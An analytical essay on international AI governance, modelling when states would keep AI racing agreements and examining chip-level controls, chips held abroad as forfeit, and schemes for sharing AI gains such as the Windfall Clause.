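| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise. A government that mostly wants to keep what it has would put it near 1, while one that values territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10. If U(W) were 3, a state with only an even chance of winning would break the agreement.

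Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that counting defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look slightly stronger than it is. Most governments would rather lose a race than lose a nuclear war. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest acceptable chance of winning falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. This change hardly affects a clear leader, which does not expect to lose.

A more serious weakness is that the model treats the danger of a race as fixed. A state far ahead can slow down, spend more on safety and still probably win. Suppose a leader with a 0.95 chance of winning puts P(doom) at 0.35. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.93, so it stays. But if it can reduce the danger to 0.15 by accepting a 0.90 chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 1.15, and it leaves. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility but consider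 it unimportant for the cases that interest them most. It matters a great deal for a commitment meant to outlast a large shift in power, because fear of catastrophe may do least to restrain a leader that is far ahead.

The lagging party could also offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. In the example with a 0.95 chance of winning and a P(doom) of 0.1, it would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to more than 1.28.

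### Verification or binding rules

FlexHEG chips could be used only to verify what each state is doing, leaving the other states to respond to violations, or they could also enforce the agreement's rules automatically. Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than automatic enforcement, provided it can deal with the risks that led to the agreement.

They reason that a state that discovers a violation can respond at once if its own chips are unrestricted. Suppose country A breaks a verification agreement and country B notices after a month. B can join the race the same day, so A has gained a month. Now suppose instead that the chips enforce the rules and A has spent two years secretly learning to get around them. B again notices after a month but needs another eight months to free its own chips, because A refuses to sign the update that would release them. A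 has gained nine months. In the model, binding rules would raise P(W|D), the first violator's chance of winning.

Verification has a drawback too, because both countries would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could switch to forbidden work overnight if the agreement collapsed. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous. In the model, a higher P(doom) makes states less willing to start the race, so this drawback may also help hold the agreement together, but it would not make the race any safer if the agreement failed anyway.

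Binding rules do better if a short violation is enough to win or to cause a disaster. Aarne and Petrie estimate that, with almost continuous verification, a violator would need to achieve this within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. If AI made such a rapid breakthrough possible, a prompt warning would be nearly useless, and only a chip that blocked the work would help.

The case for verification also weakens when one side is far ahead, because it assumes that B can race about as well as A once B knows what A is doing. If A has five times as many chips and much better models, A's chance of winning will stay above 0.5 even if B responds immediately, so verification will only give B early notice that it is about to lose. Binding rules would at least force A to defeat the controls on its chips or find chips without them.

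Petrie and Aarne's group describes temporary commitments, in which a state locks its own chips into certain rules for a fixed period and cannot undo this early. If the state promised to renew each commitment six months before the old one ended, a missed renewal would give other states six months' warning. But the leading state could still let its last commitment run out, so the warning helps only if the others can act on it.

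### Chips outside the system

Every chip made before the controls existed would be outside the system. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections, and hope that owners would send some of the old chips back for refitting. They expect the census to find most of the old chips, since a few companies own the bulk of the world's AI chips. But they accept that it would be hard to prove no government had a secret data centre.

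The old chips would matter less as the world's total computing power grew. If the total doubles every year and every new chip has controls, the old chips make up half of it after one year and about 6 per cent after four. If the total grows by only 50 per cent a year, they still make up about 20 per cent after four years.

Even a small stock of old chips without the controls could decide who benefits from a shutdown. Suppose the leader has 100 units of controlled computing power and 10 units of old chips, while all the other parties together have 60 and 3.

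| | Leader | Others | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips running | 110 | 63 | 1.7 to 1 |
| All controlled chips stop | 10 | 3 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Only the leader's controlled chips stop | 10 | 63 | 0.16 to 1 |

If every approver must sign a licence, a leader that is refused licences can refuse to license the others' chips in return. All the controlled chips then stop, and the leader's relative advantage nearly doubles. The lagging parties gain only if they can withhold licences from the leader while keeping their own chips running without its signature. That requires licences to be issued for individual chips and approved by a majority. Letting a majority extend the rules would not be enough, because the leader could install the extended rules too.

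This arrangement is much harsher than a mutual veto, and a state already ahead would be unlikely to accept it. States might agree to it earlier, while each could still imagine needing its protection. The leader would also have to persuade or intimidate fewer governments to get its licences renewed. With five approvers including itself, it would need two others under majority rule, rather than all four if approval had to be unanimous.

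### Breaking the controls

A leading state physically holds its chips, and governments have the best laboratories. Ansari notes that a state could open a chip and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. Doing this to each of thousands of chips would be unrealistically expensive. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because one hidden weakness could affect a whole production run.

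Aarne and Petrie would station observers in the factories and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to over 99 per cent with 5,000 doctored devices and falls to 0.1 per cent with a single device. The checks would therefore work much better against a plan to train a forbidden model, which needs many chips, than against the theft of model weights, which may need only one.

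Rival blocs could also avoid having to trust each other's components by each supplying its own guarantee processor for every chip. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so a hidden weakness in one would not be enough to defeat the controls. Alternatively, each bloc could design the enclosures that protect the other's chips. Both arrangements cost more, and the first still needs an enclosure that both sides trust.

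A software flaw would be much more damaging than physical tampering, because it could disable the controls on huge numbers of chips at once. Aarne and Petrie say that the possibility of such a flaw might deter states from binding rules. The danger also grows as one state pulls ahead, since the best AI systems would presumably be the best at finding these flaws. The controls could weaken just as the leader gained more reason to break them.

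Ansari argues that the controls do not need to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors cannot prevent a country from diverting uranium, but they can make detection likely. Evidence of chip tampering would also be valuable, as long as most of the leader's chips still needed licences when the other states found it. Otherwise, those states could withhold only new chips and the machines that make them.

### How long a leader would need foreign chipmakers

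Controls on existing chips cannot stop a state from making new chips that lack them. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with its own chip industry could gradually leave the agreement by making such chips, although the other states would have some time to react. They wrote in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Even the United States depended on TSMC and ASML.

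After the others withhold its licences, the leader in the table above is left with 10 units of old chips. If it can make 20 units a year without foreign help, it needs five years to get back to 110. If better AI or earlier preparation lets it make 60 a year, it needs only 20 months. The leader could shorten this further by stockpiling foreign equipment and spare parts before breaking the agreement.

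The divided supply chain restrains a leading state only if foreign suppliers are willing to cut that state off. The United States is now using the supply chain to restrain China. The MATCH Act, one of the two other bills Scott agreed to add to the defence bill, would restrict sales of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's chipmaking equipment. According to Faisal, allied governments would have 150 days to bring their export rules into line, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. For an agreement to bind the United States, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to be ready to withhold equipment and servicing from the ally that protects them.

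If China became the leader, foreign suppliers would probably have less to withhold. The third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban the sale to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If China pulled ahead despite such restrictions, it would probably be relying largely on its own chips, which would contain FlexHEG controls only if Beijing had agreed to install them. Ansari reports that assessments differ widely on how close Chinese chipmakers are to the frontier, and cites a game-theory study in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation. Export controls meant to slow China could therefore make it harder to bind China to shared rules later.

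Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately divide chipmaking so that no country or bloc could do it alone. For the United States, this would mean permanently leaving some essential step abroad, even though a domestic supply chain would make it safer if a war cut off Taiwan. A country that broke such a promise would struggle to hide it. Ansari cites an assessment that the technology for monitoring the construction of new chip factories is already mature. A new factory takes years to build and equip, so the other states could detect the breach while the leader's existing chips still needed their signatures.

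## Chips and other assets held abroad as forfeit

A leader that builds its own chip industry can eventually replace whatever foreign suppliers withhold. The loss would hurt it sooner if many of the chips it already used were in another country, whose government could seize them. Patell and Guest propose this as a form of escrow, in which a third party holds an asset that is released or forfeited under agreed conditions. In their proposal, the chips would back a US promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI gave it the means to overwhelm them. A deposit could also back smaller promises, such as paying out a share of profits.

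### Four kinds of costly signal

A rival has little reason to believe a promise that costs nothing, because anyone can make one. In 1997 Fearon described two ways for a state to attach a cost to its words: sinking costs and tying its hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of signal.

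| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs, such as building a military base in an ally's country | Reducible costs, such as a deposit that the state recovers by keeping its word |
| Paid later | Instalment costs, such as maintaining that base | Tied hands, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

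Quek's example of a reducible cost involves a threat. Bomb shelters are expensive, but a state that builds them recovers part of the expense if it goes to war, because the shelters reduce its losses. In Patell and Guest's version, the state recovers its costs by keeping the peace instead.

In 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about an invented country that threatened war over territory, and to rate how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. At a cost of 10, all four kinds of signal made the threat more believable. At a cost of 2, only the signal with reducible costs did. This is mildly encouraging for small deposits, but the participants were judging a threat rather than a reassurance, and their beliefs don't show what a dominant government would do.

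Patell and Guest doubt that public promises alone would restrain such a government. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. A dominant state would also have little to fear from foreign disapproval. Breaking the promise would still have some downside, since a country might prefer prospering as an admired power to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to prevent it.

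### Why money already spent proves nothing

Patell and Guest examine the four signals with a simple game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It chooses how large a cost to attach to its promise. State B sees the cost and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

In an invented example, both sides get 0 if A never exploits its advantage and there is no war. Each loses 2 in a preventive war. If A exploits its advantage, B loses 8, while A gains 10 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If B thinks there is an even chance that A is aggressive, it expects to lose 0.5 × 8 = 4 by waiting and 2 by attacking, so it attacks. It would wait only if the chance of exploitation were below 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent.

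A restrained A cannot reassure B by spending money it can never recover, because an aggressive A would spend any sum that a restrained one would. A restrained A would pay up to 2, which is what the war would cost it, while an aggressive A would pay up to 12, because a successful bluff avoids that cost and later brings in 10. Instalment costs also fail, because A has to pay them whether or not it exploits its advantage, so they don't affect that choice.

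A forfeit does affect the choice, because A loses it only by breaking its word. Suppose an aggressive A would gain 10 by exploiting its advantage. With a forfeit of 6, it still comes out 4 ahead. With a forfeit of 11, it ends up 1 behind and does better to leave B alone. The forfeit must be at least as large as the gain from exploitation, as in the earlier example of a divided prize.

If the forfeit is large enough, both a restrained and an aggressive A will make the deposit and then behave well, so B can't tell which type A is but no longer needs to know. Patell and Guest find that a forfeit can expose an aggressive state only if that state would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it cannot use. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 3 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up, and the forfeit is 13. If A makes the deposit, it loses 3 whether it exploits its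 advantage or not. It would lose only 2 in an immediate war, so it refuses to make the deposit. The refusal reveals that A is aggressive, and B attacks, starting the war that the deposit was meant to prevent.

A forfeit that is too small to deter every aggressive government may still prevent a preventive war. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A would gain 5 from exploitation, a 20 per cent chance that it would gain 10, and a 50 per cent chance that it is restrained. A forfeit of 6 deters the first kind of aggressive government but not the second. The chance of exploitation falls from 50 to 20 per cent, so B waits instead of attacking, though it still bears the remaining risk of disaster.

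### Hosting the leader's chips

The game assumes that A loses the forfeit if it breaks its word. To ensure this, someone else has to hold the asset beforehand, because a government that breaks its main promise can also break a written promise to pay a fine.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place a significant number of AI chips in a country it has little control over. American users would train and run models on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. Unlike money in escrow, which its owner cannot use, the chips would stay in use.

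The United States already puts some of its chips abroad for commercial reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes agreements announced in May 2025 to build advanced data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Distance matters little for training a model, though it slows down answers to users. But both countries depend on American weapons and protection, so they are unlikely to seize American chips on China's behalf. Most of the world's computing power is also still in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment puts the American share of advanced AI computing clusters at almost three-quarters as of May 2025.

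Harack and colleagues describe a two-sided version. A neutral country or an international body would run a data centre that both sides had inspected, and each side would keep some of its computing power there. They suggest that the sides raise their shares gradually and in step, so that neither has to take a large risk first. The centre could also check that the models trained there complied with the agreement, without sending sensitive files elsewhere. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, although some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

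A deposit from both sides is easier to accept, but it restrains the leader only if the penalty falls on the leader alone. Suppose A has 100 units of computing power and B has 60, and each keeps 30 per cent of its chips at the neutral site.

| What the host does after A breaks the agreement | A | B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Destroys all the chips at the site | 70 | 42 | 1.7 to 1 |
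| Destroys only A's chips | 70 | 60 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Hands A's chips to B | 70 | 90 | 0.8 to 1 |

If either side may wipe or destroy the equipment to protect its secrets, a leader about to break the agreement could destroy the other side's deposit along with its own. It would be safer to keep each side's deposit in a separate building with a separate switch. Handing over the chips is nominally the harshest penalty, but A could make them much less useful by locking them remotely before it broke the agreement.

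Hosting also puts the leader's models at risk, because a host with physical access to the machines might be able to defeat the machines' protections. The United States could respond by keeping its best models at home and using the hosted chips for routine work, but losing those chips would then matter less to it.

Harack and colleagues also mention an arrangement that keeps the chips at home. States would train models only in large data centres at known locations, and run their military AI in small ones built into shipping containers and kept at secret locations. A state that began to leave the agreement would expose its training centres to attack but keep most of its military AI, which reduces the other side's temptation to strike first. This works only if power shifts through training new models rather than running existing ones. Enforcement would also require the lagging party to bomb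 the leader's territory, which is much more dangerous than switching off machines in a third country.

### When the deposit goes back

If the agreement returns the deposit on a fixed date, or once AI reaches a certain level, an aggressive state can wait until it has the deposit back before acting. Patell and Guest see two ways around this. One is to choose an asset that the state can keep using while it is abroad, and so can leave there indefinitely. This is the main argument for chips. The other is to return the deposit long after the state reaches the agreed level of AI. If the United States reached it in 2030 and got its deposit back in 2040, its rivals would have ten years to catch up or negotiate a new settlement.

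Chips held abroad become a weaker forfeit over time, because they are outdated within a few years. Suppose a state starts with 100 units of computing power, keeps 30 abroad, and doubles its total every year. After three years it has 800 units, and the original 30 are less than 4 per cent of them. To keep 30 per cent abroad, it must have sent another 210 units, and it has to consent to each shipment. A leading state that intends to break the agreement would do so just before a large shipment was due, when it had the least to lose. A missed shipment would at least warn the other parties, and the agreement could count it as a breach.

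### How large a deposit has to be

The forfeit has to match the gain from breaking the treaty, which nobody can estimate well in advance. A deposit big enough to deter an aggressive government may be more than any American government would agree to.

Economic growth makes this worse. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. Suppose the United States deposited that sum to back a promise to pay other countries 1 per cent of its GDP each year. If it broke the promise, it would save as much as it forfeited in two years. If AI then made the American economy ten times larger, the country would save that amount in about ten weeks.

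Patell and Guest offer two tentative remedies. The deposit could grow with the American economy, though the leader would have to cooperate again with each addition. Or it could consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. These would stay rare, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up world dominance to get them back.

Chips are a better deposit than money in one respect, because the same chip can do more valuable work as models improve, so its owner loses more without it. But the leader may also become able to replace lost chips faster. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power, with 40 of them abroad, and can build an extra 60 a year in an emergency. If it loses the 40 units, it makes up the shortage in eight months. The shortage averages 20 units over that time, so the leader loses about as much work as 13 units would do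 in a year. If better AI lets it build an extra 240 a year, it makes up the shortage in two months and loses only about 3 units' worth. The value of each chip's work would have to quadruple to keep the penalty the same. The British uranium stockpile of 1947 had a similar weakness, since it too could only delay the United States.

A deposit therefore suits modest promises much better than the one Patell and Guest discuss. If breaking a promise to share model access is worth 1 to the leader, a forfeit of 2 is plenty. Chips also allow small penalties, because the host can cut off a tenth of them for a month after a missed payment. The host is more likely to do that than to destroy all the chips, and the leader has less reason to retaliate.

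### Taking the deposit back by force

A state strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might also be strong enough to raid the data centre that holds its deposit. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the host could destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack on a rival. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

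The host also has an advantage in a raid, because the leader must capture the chips in working order and the host only has to wreck them. Brookings notes that damage to the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. That would delay the leader, but the leader could repair the equipment, so the host would also need a way to ruin the chips themselves. The host is still in a better position than the allies who try to shut down data centres on American soil, because the leader's troops have to cross a border first.

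A third country could also destroy the deposit. According to Brookings, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and the fire sprinklers caused further damage. A similar attack on a deposit would leave the leader's promise unsecured, even though the leader had done nothing wrong. Brookings also warns that the United States may take on new commitments to defend important data centres abroad. American troops stationed around a deposit would protect it from drones, but they would also be well placed to seize it.

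In Patell and Guest's game for reducible costs, A loses its deposit even if B attacks first. With a deposit of 11, A would lose 13 instead of 2 if B attacked by mistake. A restrained state would want its chips back after such an attack, but the host would then have to decide who had started the war.

### Pressure on the host

The leader may not need to raid the data centre if it can frighten or pay the host into doing nothing. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the host would carry out the penalty, a leader that breaks the treaty faces an expected loss of only 6 on a deposit worth 10. To match a gain of 10, the deposit has to be worth about 16.7.

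Bribery is harder to prevent, because the leader and the host both benefit from it. Suppose the chips are worth 12 to the leader but only 5 to the host, which could use or sell them. After breaking its word, the leader can offer the host 7 to return them. The host is then 2 better off than if it had kept them, and the leader loses 7 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 it gained from the breach. A host might still refuse if it values its reputation as a neutral custodian or fears being the leader's next victim.

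Russia's dispute with Euroclear, the Belgian depository that holds much of the Russian central bank money frozen after the invasion of Ukraine, gives some idea of what a host could face. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued the central bank in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). In November the central bank itself asked the Belgian courts to have a bailiff seize documents from Euroclear's headquarters, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). The bank said the documents could show that Euroclear had coordinated with EU institutions over a change in the rules.

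Russia never agreed to put this money at risk, so the case is weak evidence on whether an agreed forfeit deters anyone. It does show that an owner can pursue the holder of its assets for years, at home and in the holder's courts. The European Union, whose economy is far larger than Russia's, also backs Euroclear. A small neutral country facing the world's leading AI power might have no such backer, and might rely on that power's AI systems for its hospitals and banks.

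Dividing the deposit among several hosts helps somewhat. If three hosts each have a 60 per cent chance of standing firm, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three give way is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single host. The leader should still expect to lose 60 per cent of the deposit on average, so a government willing to gamble is no more deterred than before. Harack and colleagues also favour several sites, but to stop any one host from demanding concessions by threatening a shutdown. Brookings raises the same concern about commercial data centres, which host governments could use as leverage over the United States in unrelated disputes and which would be expensive to move. An American government would want strong legal protection against wrongful seizure, but any such protection would also give a leader that had broken the treaty more ways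 to delay a justified seizure.

Patell and Guest also consider penalties that start automatically when sensors detect an attack, so the host would not have to decide whether to impose them. This mechanism would need reliable evidence, and someone would still have to keep the leader from disabling it.

### When the government changes

A restrained government may make the deposit, and an aggressive successor may then inherit the advantage. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk B can tolerate. Let p be the chance that A turns aggressive after making the deposit. B waits only if p is at most the cost of war divided by B's loss from exploitation. With the earlier numbers, the limit is 2 ÷ 8, so B attacks if it thinks the chance is above 25 per cent.

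This calculation assumes that every newly aggressive government will exploit its advantage, but a large enough forfeit would deter such a government. In the example, a forfeit of 11 deters any government that values dominance at 10, whenever it took office. It would not deter a successor that values dominance at 15, perhaps because power has become much easier to use. The limit of 25 per cent then applies to the chance of getting a government that the forfeit is too small to deter.

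The host's government can change too, and a new one may be friendlier to the leader or more dependent on it. Negotiators would therefore have to make the deposit large enough for the most aggressive successor and the least reliable host they consider plausible. The leader's present government would have to agree to a larger deposit than its own intentions require. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today, and they aren't sure that it should.

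## Agreements to share the gains from AI

Negotiators can use a deposit to punish a leader for breaking a promise, but they still have to decide what the leader should promise. One obvious option is a share of its gains from AI. Rivals may agree to this fairly easily while neither knows who will lead, because it insures each of them against losing, but getting the winner to pay is much harder.

### Insurance against losing

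Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of an agreement to share the gains from AI. In it, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1, and each is equally likely to win. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each, whoever wins.

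Forethought assumes that both states have logarithmic utility, meaning they value every tenfold increase in resources equally. If 1 unit is worth 0 and each tenfold increase adds 1, then 10,000 units are worth 4. An even chance of 1 unit or 10,000 is therefore worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The agreement guarantees each state 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If the American chance of winning rises to 0.95, the gamble is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 to the United States, the same as about 6,310 guaranteed units, so it refuses 5,000. China's gamble is worth only about 1.6 guaranteed units, so it would accept almost any offer. They can still reach a deal, but not an even split, which either side would refuse once its own chance of winning passed about 0.92.

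Both therefore have reason to sign early, even if they are sure to reach a deal eventually. Suppose they wait until one of them has a 0.95 chance of winning, and then agree that each gets the minimum it would accept plus half of what remains. The favourite gets about 8,150 units and the other about 1,850. Before they know which of them will be the favourite, each would value that prospect the same as a guaranteed payment of about 3,880 units, whereas signing at once gives each 5,000. If they wait until the winner is certain, the winner has no reason to offer anything.

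Forethought shows that the expected gain from a deal, compared with racing, shrinks over time whatever the starting odds. A state that is ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a little extra to sign now and still gain from the deal. The argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but it can still hold if both are quite overconfident. Each side could believe it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, which cannot be true of both, and still prefer the even split.

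### How much depends on the assumed utility

These results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. The table repeats the example for a state whose utility is the square root of its resources, so that four times as much is worth twice as much, and for one whose utility is proportional to its resources.

| How the state values resources | Guaranteed units worth as much as an even gamble | Least it would accept with a 0.95 chance | Chance above which it refuses an even split |
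|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 6,310 | 0.92 |
| Square root | 2,550 | 9,030 | 0.70 |
| In proportion | 5,000 | 9,500 | 0.50 |

A state of the last kind gains nothing from insurance. With logarithmic utility and Forethought's numbers, winning is worth only 1.08 times as much as an even split. If winning were worth 1.5 times as much, and losing were still worth 0, a state would refuse the even split once its chance of winning exceeded 0.67.

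Logarithmic utility seems reasonable for a population's standard of living, since people who are already rich gain less from further wealth. It is less convincing for military power. A government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival gets little from equal shares, however large they are.

The same assumption affects whether the winner would share. A winner with 10,000 units that owes 5,000 can raise its utility from 3.70 to 4 by keeping everything. It would do better to hand over the 5,000 if breaking its word carried a risk of more than about 7.5 per cent of ending up with 1 unit. For a state whose utility rises in proportion to its resources, the risk would have to be about 50 per cent. But a state with a truly decisive advantage faces little such risk, so the insurance argument explains why states would sign but not why the winner would keep its word.

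A smaller promise would be easier to keep and still provide much of the insurance. Suppose the winner gives the loser 1,000 units and keeps 9,000. With even odds and logarithmic utility, each side would value this agreement in advance as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, thirty times the value of having no agreement. The winner would then gain so little by breaking its promise that a risk of ruin just over 1 per cent would deter it. A state with a 0.95 chance of winning would also still accept this split, if it came out ahead as expected.

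### Cash payments from future profits

States could share money, ownership or the AI itself, and these leave the lagging parties with very different things if the leader stops cooperating:

| What the leader shares | When the others receive it | What they keep after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | After each year's profits | Past payments |
| Shares | Before the profits exist | A claim under the leader's law |
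| Remote access to models | Continuously | Nothing |
| Models on the others' own chips | As each model is finished | The models already delivered |

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an early plan for sharing cash, proposed that AI companies, rather than states, promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of output, and half of any profits above that.

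In one example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes a total of $488 billion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion.

Signing early is cheap because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million for a company with a 1 per cent chance of reaching that level and then paying the same sum every year for ever. They compare this to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax.

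But one year's payment in 2060 would be about 750 times what the whole promise cost in 2019, which would give the company a strong reason to escape it. Leike (2020) points out in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could spend trillions looking for a loophole in a text that might have cost $10 million to draft. Under the rates above, with the same world output, that company would owe about $1.7 trillion for the year. It could outspend the drafters by almost 170,000 to 1 and still save money if it escaped the payment. In Leike's most lopsided real example, a libel case that McDonald's brought against two campaigners, the ratio was below 1,000 to 1. A reader reasonably replied that extra legal spending brings diminishing returns, but even a small chance of success would justify a very large budget here.

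Even a contract without loopholes might not be worth obeying. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law, argues that a company close to a breakthrough would usually do better to break the contract. Courts disregard losses they consider too speculative, and a windfall may look speculative until just before it arrives. Suppose the company owes 100, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a court makes it pay that plus 10 in costs. Breaking the contract would then cost it 44 on average, instead of 100. A leading state would risk even less, since no court could seize its property at home.

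Escrow, the usual remedy when one party does not trust the other to pay, cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, as Forethought notes. In its example, each state has 10 units at signing. If the future winner put all 10 in escrow, they would cover only 0.2 per cent of the 5,000 it might owe, so it would rather forfeit them than pay. Escrow would work better if governments later auctioned the new resources (Forethought's examples include rights to sunlight and stars), because today's wealth could then buy a proportional share. It would not help if the leader kept the resources or gave them to its own citizens.

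### Shares issued in advance

Shares avoid the problem of size, because they become more valuable as the company or project earns more. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan reserves 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, those that neither attack members nor train very large models without permission. Forethought would divide half of this equally among the countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1 per cent of their combined population would hold about 0.076 per cent of the project. If the project made $10 trillion a year, that country would receive $7.6 billion a year.

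A country that broke the rules could lose its good standing and therefore its share of the reserve. The United States would face no equivalent loss if it stopped the payments, so the reserve gives the lagging parties a stronger reason to comply than it gives the leader.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world, including strategic rivals, buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Any one country might own up to 20 per cent, and some shares could carry far more votes than others. Bostrom argues that property law is better established than any institution invented for AGI. Powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose any seizure of shares.

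Bostrom accepts that the host government might expropriate investors anyway. American arms manufacturers reduce this risk by lobbying and by spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AI company with vast profits and few employees would be a more tempting target, particularly if the public blamed it for destroying jobs.

The underlying weakness is that a share is a legal claim that depends on the host country's law. The host government can nationalise the company, forbid payments to foreigners or force them to sell. It can also take their income less openly through taxes. Suppose foreigners own 40 per cent of a company that earns 100. A special tax of 90 per cent reduces their income from 40 to 4. It also takes 54 from domestic shareholders, but the government can return that through other tax cuts and keep the 36 taken from foreigners. Influential domestic shareholders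 might then have little reason to object.

Bostrom's safeguards include treaties, foreign holding companies, data centres abroad and shutdown keys shared among several countries. The physical safeguards would work as a deposit or a kill switch and have the same limits. Bostrom expects rivals to continue their own AI programmes, since Washington might pay them dividends and still refuse to sell them the best systems.

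Shareholders can lose out without any government action. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* discusses a windfall clause that pays in stock options or in bonds that convert into shares. The company could still attract investors by selling new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. But whoever controlled the company could also issue such shares to make the beneficiaries' shares nearly worthless.

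OpenAI has replaced one promise to share future gains with another. Its earlier structure capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit parent. The company abandoned the cap in October 2025, and Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* describes investors' returns as now unlimited. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, with more to come if the company reaches a certain valuation. The nonprofit gained a large and definite stake but lost its claim to everything above the cap, which would have mattered most if profits became enormous. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, and OpenAI made concessions, but nobody has comparable authority over a leading state.

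### Access to the models themselves

Lagging states could ask for AI models instead of a share of the money the models earn. Under Forethought's plan, countries in good standing could buy cheap, restricted access to some of the project's models over the internet, but the host could cut off that access at any time.

Aarne and Petrie suggest using FlexHEG chips to make access more durable. The leader would place a finished model on chips in other countries. The chips would run the model without letting anyone copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not see what users were doing. The leader could charge a market price for the model but could not take it back.

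This would work only if the leader had no other control over the chips. If the parties could veto each other's chip licences, the leader could disable its model abroad by refusing to sign the renewals. Negotiators would have to choose between letting the leader restrain the others' chips and guaranteeing the others permanent access to the model.

A guarantee for one model also does not cover the next. Suppose each new model arrives six months after the last and does twice as much useful work per chip. Two years after the leader stops sharing, the latest model the other parties have does one-sixteenth as much work per chip as the leader's. They can still use it for medicine, research or defence against cyberattacks, so they are considerably better off than they would be with a worthless claim to future payments.

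Chips could enforce continued sharing by blocking a new model from running until its developer had shared it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be technically difficult without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow agent. Escrow makes more sense for models than for future profits, because the agent can hold a finished model. But the leader would have to hand over the model before using it, and the rule would not apply to any of the leader's chips that lacked FlexHEG controls.

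### Renegotiating in stages

States may hesitate to divide all future wealth before they know what it will consist of. Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, twenty years, and commit the parties to negotiate the rest towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

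A time limit reduces the damage from mistakes, but it also gives up much of the insurance. If one state has a 0.95 chance of a decisive advantage when the first agreement ends, it will demand at least 6,310 of the next 10,000 units, even if the two states divided everything equally until then. If it already has the advantage, it need not offer anything. Both sides can foresee this, so they may start racing for a better bargaining position before the first agreement expires, and that agreement could collapse too.

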